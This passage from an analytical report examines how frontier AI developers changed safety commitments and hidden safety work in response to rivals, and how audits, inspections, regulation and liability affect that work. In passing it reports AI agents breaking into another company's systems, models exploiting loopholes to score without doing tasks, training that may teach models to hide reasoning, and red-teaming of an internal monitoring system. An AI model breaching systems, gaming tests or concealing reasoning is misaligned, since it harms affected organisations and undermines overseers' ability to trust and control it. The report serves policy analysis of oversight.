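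If a rival withdrew a safety pledge, that wouldn't necessarily trigger a clause either. OpenAI's clause depends on the capability of another developer's model and the safeguards around it, so a rival could withdraw its safety framework without changing OpenAI's obligations, as long as the rival's actual safeguards remained comparable. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework came closer to a rule about pledges. One sentence made adoption of the company's safety protocols partly dependent on whether others adopted similar ones, but the company removed it seven months later.

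## What developers did as rivals' commitments changed

Competitor clauses describe what a developer may do if a rival becomes less careful. It is harder to establish what developers have actually done, because outsiders can follow their pledges closely but seldom learn about their safety staff or computing power.

Suppose again that A retreats from a public commitment. B might compensate by doing more hidden work, or it might join a general decline and cut both visible and hidden work. It might also replace one visible output with another, such as a promise to pause with regular risk reports, while keeping its hidden work about the same. The table uses invented numbers to show what each hypothesis could mean for a developer that starts with 40 people on published tests and 60 on hidden work.

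| Hypothesis | People on visible work | People on hidden work | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | 40 on tests | 75 | Hidden work stays flat or falls |
| General decline | 30 on tests | 45 | Hidden work holds up while tests shrink |
| Swap | 30 on tests, 10 on risk reports | 60 | Hidden work changes a lot |

Published tests shrink by the same amount in a general decline as in a swap, so an outsider who sees only the tests can't tell which is happening. B's change counts as a response to A's retreat only if B made it after learning of the retreat and wasn't about to make it anyway.

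There are four kinds of evidence: visible conduct that outsiders can check, such as the release of a model without a safety report; self-reports, in which developers describe their own hidden work; leaks from insiders who speak without permission; and other press reports, which depend on what journalists could observe or estimate.

### Early promises on testing

In July 2023, seven American companies promised the White House that they would test the security of their AI systems before release, partly through independent experts. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a more international group of companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. The Seoul promise is easier to check because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier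 Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve companies that published one and six that didn't, including Mistral in France and Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai.

The Future of Life Institute found that by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all updated their safety frameworks, while Mistral and Z.ai still had none. These visible updates are weak evidence against a general decline in which one company's failure to keep a promise led the others to give up. The evidence is weak because maintaining a document takes little work, and the law gave the leading developers another reason to do it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own rules.

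The best-documented shortfall in hidden safety investment also dates from these years. According to leaks, OpenAI's Superalignment team received far less than the 20% of computing power that the company had promised it. Developers were still adding safety commitments at the time, so a rival's retreat probably didn't cause the shortfall. Hidden work can therefore fall short for purely internal reasons, and those reasons could also explain a later shortfall that follows a rival's retreat.

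### Weaker wording in 2025

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, which they derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% on a criterion if it didn't mention the practice and 100% if it met the highest standard. A firm promise earned more than a phrase such as "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and the median was 18%. Anthropic's score applies to its old policy, before it dropped its commitment to pause.

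A company that copied the best provision for each criterion from the twelve frameworks would score 54%. Most developers could therefore have promised much more without inventing anything. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped to write G42's framework.

Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, xAI between February and August 2025 and Google DeepMind between its versions 2.0 and 3.0. The table lists some of the changes that lowered their scores.

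| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside teams will test its safeguards | It may show outside teams unredacted versions of its publications |
| xAI | It will notify law enforcement immediately | It may notify law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind | It will update its written case for a model's safety | It may update the case if monitoring suggests a need |
| Google DeepMind | Names three internal councils that oversee risk | Refers to an "appropriate governance function" |

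Neither company clearly justified the changes. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that internal practice may not have changed with the wording. The revisions are therefore compatible with all three hypotheses about hidden work.

xAI's conduct is more informative than its wording. It released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests, although its framework had promised to share evaluation results. The draft framework had also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final version, published in August, no longer contained any. The timing suggests that xAI was adapting its rules to its own product. Competition may still have influenced the release date, but nothing in this sequence requires a rival to have retreated first.

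A rival that had read only the frameworks could easily have misjudged who was more careful. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20% in Stelling and colleagues' study of the frameworks, while AI Lab Watch, a tracker that also considers safety research and model cards, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. For 16 of the study's 65 criteria, the best provision came from a company outside the five leading developers. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to act on them.

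### The 2026 safety index

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a version that no longer committed it to pause. In the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, published in July, reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models approached specified dangers, and that some of the new rules depended on what competitors did.

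Seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and information sharing. They used public documents, journalism and the developers' survey answers, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Each reviewer gave letter grades in the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each area and then across the six. The table shows the results alongside the previous edition's grades and Stelling and colleagues' framework scores.

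| Developer | Framework score, 2025 | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Overall grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| Meta | 21% | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | No framework | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No framework | D− | D− |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No framework | D | F |
| Mistral | No framework | Not graded | F |

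The grades do not show that weaker pause pledges went with a general decline in safety work. Of the four developers that weakened their pledges (the first four rows), only OpenAI received a lower grade, and the drop was slight. The index lists OpenAI's average of 2.28 as a C in its table and a C+ in its text. Meta's grade rose. xAI and DeepSeek, which are not among the four, both dropped from D to F.

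This comparison is crude because the grades partly reflect the pledges themselves, and because the institute added two indicators and a reviewer between the two editions. A developer can also lose marks by disclosing less. For the first time since the index began, xAI didn't answer the survey, and its grade may have fallen partly for that reason as well as because of its conduct.

One expert reviewer judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but nobody has measured its effect on other developers' work. OpenAI adopted its competitor clause in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, so the clause can't have been a response to that change. Anthropic's new policy took effect only 99 days before the index stopped collecting evidence, so the index could include a rival's hidden response only if it happened and became public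 in that time.

A developer may follow its rivals in dropping one commitment but accept a loss to keep another. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. But Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract.

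The index acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, so reviewers struggle to distinguish poor practice from poor transparency. They couldn't assess investment in protecting model weights at all. Axios reports that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises developers whose customers can download a model and add their own safety controls. These points are reasons for caution about small differences in grades, but they don't invalidate the finding about pause pledges, which anyone can check against the published documents.

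### What is known about hidden inputs

There is much less information about what developers put into safety work. The table lists the main figures and statements, several of which come from the same survey.

| Input | What is known | Kind of evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff at Z.ai | More than 10 technical people work on safety | Self-report | Any earlier or later figure |
| Staff at Anthropic | About 150 engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work in 2026 | Self-report | How many did this work before, and how the 150 were divided |
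| Staff at several developers | The people focused on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight | Press estimate | A count |
| Computing power at OpenAI | A promise of 20% for one team, of which 1 to 2% reportedly arrived | Leak | How OpenAI counted the 20%, and what later teams received |
| Testing time at OpenAI | Outside tests ended after a period of broad internal use | Self-report | The number of weeks, for this model and earlier ones |

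None of these figures forms a series, which makes it impossible to compare the period before a rival's retreat with the period after it.

The most substantial sign of an increase is Anthropic's account of August 2026. The company said that it had paused some training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise, and moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. If the engineers were divided evenly, only about 50 went to security. Reliability may mostly mean keeping the service running for customers, which Anthropic would pay for whatever its rivals did. The move still suggests that hidden work can grow at a company that has recently weakened its pledges. But it followed revelations that AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, which is reason enough to strengthen security, so it doesn't suggest that Anthropic was compensating for its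 rivals.

Developers also report how thoroughly they test and whether they follow their own rules. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented its safety framework, Anthropic and Meta said they had implemented most of theirs, and OpenAI said implementation was in progress. The reviewers nonetheless graded OpenAI's framework above Google DeepMind's. A modest framework is easier to implement fully than a demanding one.

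OpenAI also told the institute that it had not tried to train GPT-5.5 to excel at dangerous tasks, which is one way to find out how much harm a determined attacker could do with a model. It considered it sufficient to test a version that doesn't refuse requests, because outsiders can't download GPT-5.5 and retrain it. OpenAI had done such training in biology and cyberattacks for an earlier model that anyone could download. A developer may therefore test less for a reason unrelated to its rivals, and a simple count of tests would not show this.

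Developers sometimes report their own mistakes. They read their models' written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour, but rewarding or penalising that reasoning in training may teach a model to disguise it. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally trained some released models this way. It said it had corrected the fault and found no clear evidence of damage. Without the disclosure, few outsiders would have known about the fault or the repair.

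Promises of money are also hard to interpret. In March 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit connected to the company, committed to investing at least $1 billion within twelve months, with "AI resilience" as one of its main areas. Some of this will pay for independent testing and safety research outside OpenAI. The commitment doesn't specify how much will go to such work, or show whether OpenAI's own safety teams will gain or lose staff in the meantime.

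### Pledges that rose together

Developers also respond when rivals strengthen their commitments. Within days of each other in mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development. But according to the index, both would do so only if well-funded developers in several countries, including China, stopped under the same verifiable terms.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that companies should pace the development of their most capable models. Anthropic also promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the essay appeared at 10 a.m. in Washington and that Elon Musk, who runs xAI's successor, SpaceXAI, endorsed it an hour later, although he had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown.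 OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind followed at 7 p.m. Altman also pledged that day that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

This is the clearest case in which one developer's public pledge led another to make the same pledge. OpenAI promised more after Anthropic did, which fits the idea that pledges can be strategic complements. But the inputs arrived later than the pledges and in different amounts. After 33 days, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give METR employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received access roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. OpenAI named its assessors after 65 days, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

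Several safety researchers believe that OpenAI delivered less than it had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, said that the assessors have very narrow tasks and that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, said the company had overpromised in September and wanted to "quietly walk back" its promise. Korbak's view carries weight because he had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators, though as a former employee he may also have a grievance. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

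Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but agrees that it falls short of Altman's pledge. He also notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, which it had signed at the end of September, and didn't mention the pledge. If OpenAI was acting mainly on the Accord, it might have appointed the same assessors without any promise from Anthropic.

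Press reports suggest that both companies were also less open in private than their announcements implied. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more flexible. The public can see the final terms, but not how much each company conceded or whether it did so because of its rival, the evaluators or the press.

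The developers kept competing after the September statements. Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do, a visible and potentially expensive delay. Anthropic went ahead with its own share sale. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released new models by 19 November, including the flagships Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic then paused the general release of further advanced models before the end of the month, so whether it appeared restrained depended on which week of November an observer considered.

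### Why the record can't settle the matter

The events that might have influenced B usually influenced its rivals at the same time. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend a new model within days of its release, and later restricted one of OpenAI's. In July OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other developers then admitted similar failures. When the chief executives made their September statements, the congressional elections were less than two months away and politicians were demanding action. In the same week that OpenAI announced its assessors, California sued the company, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro.

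Each of these events gave developers a reason to do more safety work, whatever their rivals had promised, and some also gave them a reason to advertise it. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first might have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, their statements would prove to be a bid for favourable regulation or an election tactic.

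There are also too few developers for a simple count to be convincing. Suppose A retreats, and each of its four main rivals independently has an even chance of increasing its hidden work that year for unrelated reasons. All four will increase it in one year out of 16 on average, even if none responds to A's retreat. If there is also an even chance of a major incident that makes all four do more, the probability of a unanimous increase rises to about 53% (0.5 + 0.5 × 1/16). Such an increase after A's retreat would therefore be weak evidence that rivals were compensating for it.

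Outsiders see a biased sample of the changes developers make to hidden safety work. Suppose half of all changes are increases and half are cuts, and developers announce 60% of the increases but only 10% of the cuts. Increases will then make up about 86% of the announcements. Leaks probably overrepresent cuts, because employees have more reason to risk their jobs over a cut than over an increase. Combining leaks with announcements cancels the two biases only if they are equally strong, and nobody knows how strong either is.

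Selective disclosure makes a swap especially hard to rule out. After weakening its pause commitment, Anthropic promised regular Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals. These visible outputs replaced another, as the swap hypothesis predicts. But Anthropic may have increased its hidden work in the same months, as its August account suggests. Its older projects may also have lost people to the new ones. The hypotheses describe different combinations of visible and hidden changes, and outsiders know only fragments of the hidden changes even at Anthropic, one of the more open developers.

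### Data that would separate the hypotheses

A useful dataset would record, month by month, how many people each developer had on safety work, how much computing power those people used and how many weeks the developer spent testing each model. The records would need to start at least a year before A's retreat, so that researchers could see what B was already planning. Their definitions would also need to stay the same, so that people on a renamed team weren't counted as new hires.

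If B is compensating for A's retreat, its hidden safety staff and computing power should grow after it learns of the retreat, especially in areas where A's work had also protected B. If safety investment is declining generally, both should shrink, along with testing time. If B is swapping one published output for another, the records should show people moving between those outputs while research and internal monitoring keep their resources. Computing power may be the better early sign because hiring is slow.

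Researchers would then need a comparison to remove the effect of shared events. Suppose B competes with A for the same customers, while C serves a different market but faces the same incidents and laws. Both start with 60 people on hidden work. Six months after A's retreat, B has 70 and C has 75. C's growth suggests that shared events would have added 15 people at B as well, so A's retreat may have left B with five fewer people than it would otherwise have had, even though B's growth alone looks like compensation for the retreat. If C had grown only to 62, the same calculation would suggest that A's retreat added eight people at B.

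This comparison isolates only the effect of competition for customers. If A's retreat increases a shared hazard, C has as much reason to respond as B does, so subtracting C's growth removes the response that researchers want to find. To detect that response, they would need a retreat that wasn't caused by an event affecting the rivals too, such as one that followed a court ruling against A alone. A sudden change at several rivals just after such a retreat, with no incident or new law to explain it, would be good evidence that they were reacting to A.

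Internal documents could help show whether B was compensating for A in a single case. A budget request for ten more researchers "because A has stopped this work" would be much stronger evidence than ten hires with no stated reason. Anyone studying the case would also need the requests that managers rejected, because a rejected request would show that B had considered compensating and decided against it. The most convincing documents would be those B wrote before it knew anyone would study them.

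Outside tests of finished models can partly substitute for seeing hidden safety work, since good work should eventually change how models behave. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker that the safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures, among other things, how often a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. On a different test, in which attackers hide instructions in material that the model reads, two other Google models did best, with attacks succeeding in 2.3% and 2.5% of cases.

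Google's models were among the worst on one test and the best on another, so one such score can't measure a developer's hidden effort. Repeated measurements over several years would be more useful, particularly if they covered models from before and after a rival weakened its commitments. They would still lag behind the safety work, and Gray Swan would have to keep some scenarios secret so that developers couldn't train their models on them.

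## What changes when hidden work is audited

Outside tests of finished models reveal hidden safety work only late and imprecisely. An auditor who examines the work itself can see it sooner, which may change how much of it developers do.

Hidden work may earn a reward once outsiders can see it. In the two-input example, B does 5 units of visible work and 2 of hidden work when customers reward only the visible kind. If an audit led customers to reward both kinds equally, B would do 4 units of each, and its total would rise from 7 to 8.

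Rivals can react to audited work too, sometimes by doing less. In the one-input example without race pressure, A chooses an effort of 5 if it wrongly believes that B's effort is 2. If an audit showed that B's effort was 4, A would cut its own to 4.

Audits can also make agreements possible. In the same example, each developer chooses 4 when it decides alone and gets a payoff of 56. If both chose 4.8, each would get 57.6. Without an audit, B could promise 4.8 and secretly do 3.6, which would raise its payoff to about 59 and lower A's to 54. A would have little reason to sign unless someone could check B's work. Fudenberg and Koh's race model similarly implies that firms find mutual restraint harder to sustain the longer a rival's acceleration stays hidden.

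### Three ways to look inside a developer

The table compares three audit designs. What each one reveals in practice depends on its terms.

| Design | What outsiders can observe | Who observes it | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | Staff numbers, testing time and shares of computing power, if the developer publishes them | Everyone, including rivals | The quality of the work, and details that would help attackers |
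| Inspection by an outside auditor | The records, models and controls that the terms cover | The auditor; others see its conclusions | Work outside the terms, and often work between visits |
| Evaluators embedded in the company | Training, internal use and monitoring as they happen | A few evaluators; others see their reports | Whatever the evaluators lack the time or permission to examine |

Disclosure is the only design that gives rivals the figures themselves. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some information would help attackers and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. But outsiders would need the computing details to compare developers' hidden work. They would also have to trust the published figures and, as with OpenAI's promised 20%, know what the developer had counted.

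An inspector can see more of a developer's work than the public can, and can test the developer's account of that work. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on AI speeding up AI research, and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its models were used. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. The review shows that an inspector can publicly disagree with the company it inspects, though it doesn't show how many people Anthropic employs on safety.

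Inspections can also cover a whole company instead of one model. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR sent each developer a private report, and the developers decided which non-public information METR could disclose, so rivals learned much less than METR did. In October, METR published the results of a narrower inspection. One METR employee and one from the research group Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities.

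Embedded evaluators can watch a model before it is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model. Apollo Research sells the kind of expertise it recommends, but the point about timing doesn't depend on its motives.

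The terms for embedded evaluators vary greatly. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers at Anthropic. Evaluators in the lowest tier need permission to publish, while those in the middle tier don't. METR, which has employee-like access, is the only evaluator in the top tier. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it considers a removal justified.

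Anthropic compares this arrangement with the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies that large banks get whole teams of examiners, and that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time reading internal documents. Similarly, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the investigators of the Hugging Face incident spent six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

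OpenAI's programme is narrower than Anthropic's arrangement with METR. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. One researcher told the US radio network NPR that assessors have no access to OpenAI's internal messaging system. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to talk to other employees.

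These limits also affect what the public learns. Under terms quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo Research may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so. OpenAI can ask for confidential evidence to be removed, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, argues that an investigation on such terms isn't truly independent. Other critics without a lawsuit have made similar complaints.

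None of OpenAI's four assessors has been publicly assigned to measure how many people or how much computing power the company devotes to safety. The programme may therefore reveal a lot about whether OpenAI's safeguards work without showing whether its hidden safety effort rises or falls after a rival pulls back on safety. METR's broader access at Anthropic might let it track such changes, but only if it chose to and could publish the figures.

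### How much inspection is enough

An inspector doesn't need to check everything if a developer has enough to lose from failing an inspection. In *Contract Design With Safety Inspections*, Fallah and Jordan (2023) model a buyer that pays a firm for a service but can't see whether the firm took a costly safety step. The firm loses its payment if skipping the step causes harm or is discovered in a random inspection.

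Let T be the payment, s the cost of the safety step, q the chance that skipping it causes harm, and i the chance of an inspection. A firm that skips the step keeps its payment with probability (1 − i)(1 − q). It therefore takes the step if

T × [1 − (1 − i)(1 − q)] ≥ s.

Suppose the payment is $100 million, the step costs $8 million, and skipping it causes harm 1% of the time. Without inspections, skipping the step would save the firm $8 million and lose it only $1 million on average. About a 7% chance of inspection is enough to make skipping unprofitable. If the payment were only $20 million, the chance would have to be about 39%.

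Even certain inspection wouldn't change the firm's choice if failing had no consequences for the firm. Paying the firm more can't always replace inspections. Fallah and Jordan prove that when harm is rare enough, the firm will skip the safety step even if the buyer pays it the service's full value.

They also find that a buyer with too few inspectors may leave out firms that are expensive to inspect, even if those firms are otherwise identical to the rest. A firm can therefore benefit from making itself harder to inspect. A developer that restricts evaluators' access for good security reasons could still benefit in this way.

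Inspectors also need an incentive to be thorough. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models private inspectors that AI companies must hire under government supervision. Companies see how thorough an inspector is before deciding how careful to be. Suppose thorough work costs an inspector 1 unit more than superficial work, and the government pays inspectors 5 units for each careless company they catch. If a thorough inspector makes every company careful, it catches nobody and loses 1 unit. A superficial inspector also catches nobody but avoids the extra cost, so inspectors choose superficial work and companies become careless.

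Bova and colleagues recommend paying inspectors unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour. A thorough inspector then earns 5 − 1 = 4, while a superficial one earns 5 only if the government doesn't discover what they missed. In this illustration, thorough work pays better as long as the government discovers more than 20% of such failures. Someone therefore has to check the inspectors, as the researchers in Gujarat did when they repeated some of the pollution auditors' measurements.

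### Audit rules in December 2026

Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control: safeguards and monitoring, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The Accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. Each company can therefore choose an auditor and agree on terms that suit it.

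The companies met American officials on 3 December, before the main deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have a board committee review compliance by then.

The Accord is voluntary and has no penalties, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. In Fallah and Jordan's terms, a company that fails an audit loses nothing unless customers, investors or the press punish it, which they can do only if they learn the result. The Accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Even a strict version wouldn't slow the race in Gan's model, because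 the Accord covers safety controls, not speed.

The European Commission has stronger powers under the European Union's AI Act. It can demand documents from companies that provide general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through independent experts, and require changes. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine these companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. If a required safety measure cost €30 million, a 10% chance of the maximum fine would be enough to make compliance worthwhile. Rivals would still not see most of what the Commission examines.

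Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Their effect on hidden work will depend partly on whether auditors examine records from the whole year or only the controls in place when they visit. The second kind of audit could encourage developers to increase their effort just for the visit, as nursing homes did for their inspectors.

Other American proposals would make outside checks more uniform. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that in September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis had proposed one like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American brokers. OpenAI also backed the FRONTIER Act, a proposal in the House of Representatives that would require developers to embed outside evaluators.

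A body that used the same definitions at every company could count safety staff and computing power consistently, which no developer can do alone. But a body that could only run tests before release would mostly see finished models. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools, such as a requirement that companies fix the faults testers find.

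### Effort may leave the work that nobody audits

Auditing one hidden input may lead a developer to neglect the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts this when the inputs compete for the same people. The problem is serious because auditors can check some work, such as monitoring internal use, much more easily than research into dangers that don't exist yet.

Extending the two-input example to three inputs shows the size of the effect. Suppose B divides its safety work among published tests, internal monitoring and long-term research. As before, the first unit of safety is worth 9 to B, each further unit is worth one less, and customers pay 3 per unit for work they can see. Audited work earns the same payment as the tests. In the last row, the auditor picks either monitoring or research at random after B has done the work.

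| What the audit covers | Published tests | Monitoring | Research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Monitoring | 3.75 | 3.75 | 0.75 | 8.25 |
| Monitoring or research, chosen at random | 3.75 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 8.25 |

The predictable audit halves B's research, so the objection is correct. But it also more than doubles B's monitoring and raises its total safety work. The public is worse off only if a unit of research is worth more than twice as much as a unit of either other kind of work.

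The random audit achieves the same total and also increases research. It requires an auditor who can choose what to examine and can judge both kinds of work. The METR assessment at OpenAI partly meets this requirement, because METR can set its own priorities, but only within one selected training run. If an auditor can't judge research at all, a guaranteed research budget might help more than a wider audit.

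### Weak rules can lead others to do less

A rule can lower total safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it, for example for use in hospitals. The developer first chooses how safe to make the model, and the specialist can then make it safer. The two share the revenue, which grows with the final level of safety.

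In the simplest example, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each party's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Suppose the developer and the specialist always split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each adds 0.25 and the final level is 0.5. Now a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach at least 0.49, but requires nothing of the developer. The developer can stop its safety work, because the specialist must reach 0.49 anyway or give up its revenue. The final level falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

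| Minimum level required | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 from the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.6 from the specialist | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.5 from the developer, 1 from the specialist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The loss can be larger than in this example. If the developer and the specialist split revenue equally, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to that minimum. A minimum below 0.375 has no effect, because the developer earns more by continuing its own safety work. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies get some of the revenue, some weak rule on the specialist alone will backfire.

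A strict enough rule on the specialist raises safety but leaves it paying for nearly all the work. Regulating both parties, as in the last row, doubles safety, and both earn more than they did without regulation. They couldn't achieve this with an unenforced promise. If the developer kept its promise and added 0.5, the specialist would do better by adding only 0.25, which would give it a payoff of 0.313 and the developer 0.125. The developer would foresee this and add less too.

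A rule on developer A may lead its rival B to do less, even though the two aren't partners in a supply chain and so the rule doesn't oblige B's customers or anyone else to make up for B's cuts. In the one-input example without race pressure, a rule that raises A's effort from 4 to 6 leads B to cut its effort from 4 to 3, so the total rises only from 8 to 9. Requiring 4.8 from both would raise the total to 9.6. A rule that covers only some developers, such as the Accord, could similarly give the others a reason to rely on those it covers.

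The model also assumes that the regulator observes safety exactly and that every company obeys the rule. If a regulator could check only published tests, a common rule on tests could still let both companies cut their hidden research. The rule needs to cover every company and as much of their important work as auditors can verify.

### Rules on inputs and liability for outcomes

Liability can encourage hidden work without an audit because it makes a developer pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a private research project costs B $5 million and lowers the chance of a $500 million accident from 3% to 1%. The project prevents $10 million of harm on average. If B must pay for all the harm it causes, it will fund the project even if nobody outside the company learns about it.

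Liability also leaves B free to choose the cheapest way to prevent the accident. A rule requiring twenty more safety staff might cost twice as much as the research project and achieve less. To set such a rule, the regulator needs to know which inputs work, and the developer usually knows its own systems better than the regulator does.

This advantage depends on whether victims can prove what caused the harm. If they could do so in only 40% of cases, the project would save B $4 million in damages, so B would reject it. Requiring the project and auditing it could still secure the full benefit. Liability also gives B only a weak incentive to prevent disasters that would bankrupt it many times over.

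In a negligence case, a court must decide whether the developer took reasonable care as well as whether its system caused the harm, so it has to reconstruct hidden safety work after the accident. Strict liability requires only proof that the system caused the harm. Audits done before the accident would make the reconstruction easier, but they could also make developers more reluctant to let auditors record problems that a court might later use against them.

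Legal action can come too late to prevent harm. California sued OpenAI only after the breach at Hugging Face and the other alleged incidents. According to ITPro, the state accuses OpenAI of an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development before safety. A successful case could still lead OpenAI and its rivals to spend more on hidden safety work.

An audited minimum and full liability would also affect B differently after A withdraws a pledge. Suppose B has 60 safety researchers and the law requires at least 40. If race pressure increases, B can cut 20 researchers and still pass every audit. Full liability would make B weigh the extra accidents that each cut might cause, including cuts above the legal minimum. But B might still make cuts, even below 40, if reaching the market first were worth more than the expected damages, whereas an enforced minimum would prevent B from going below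 40.
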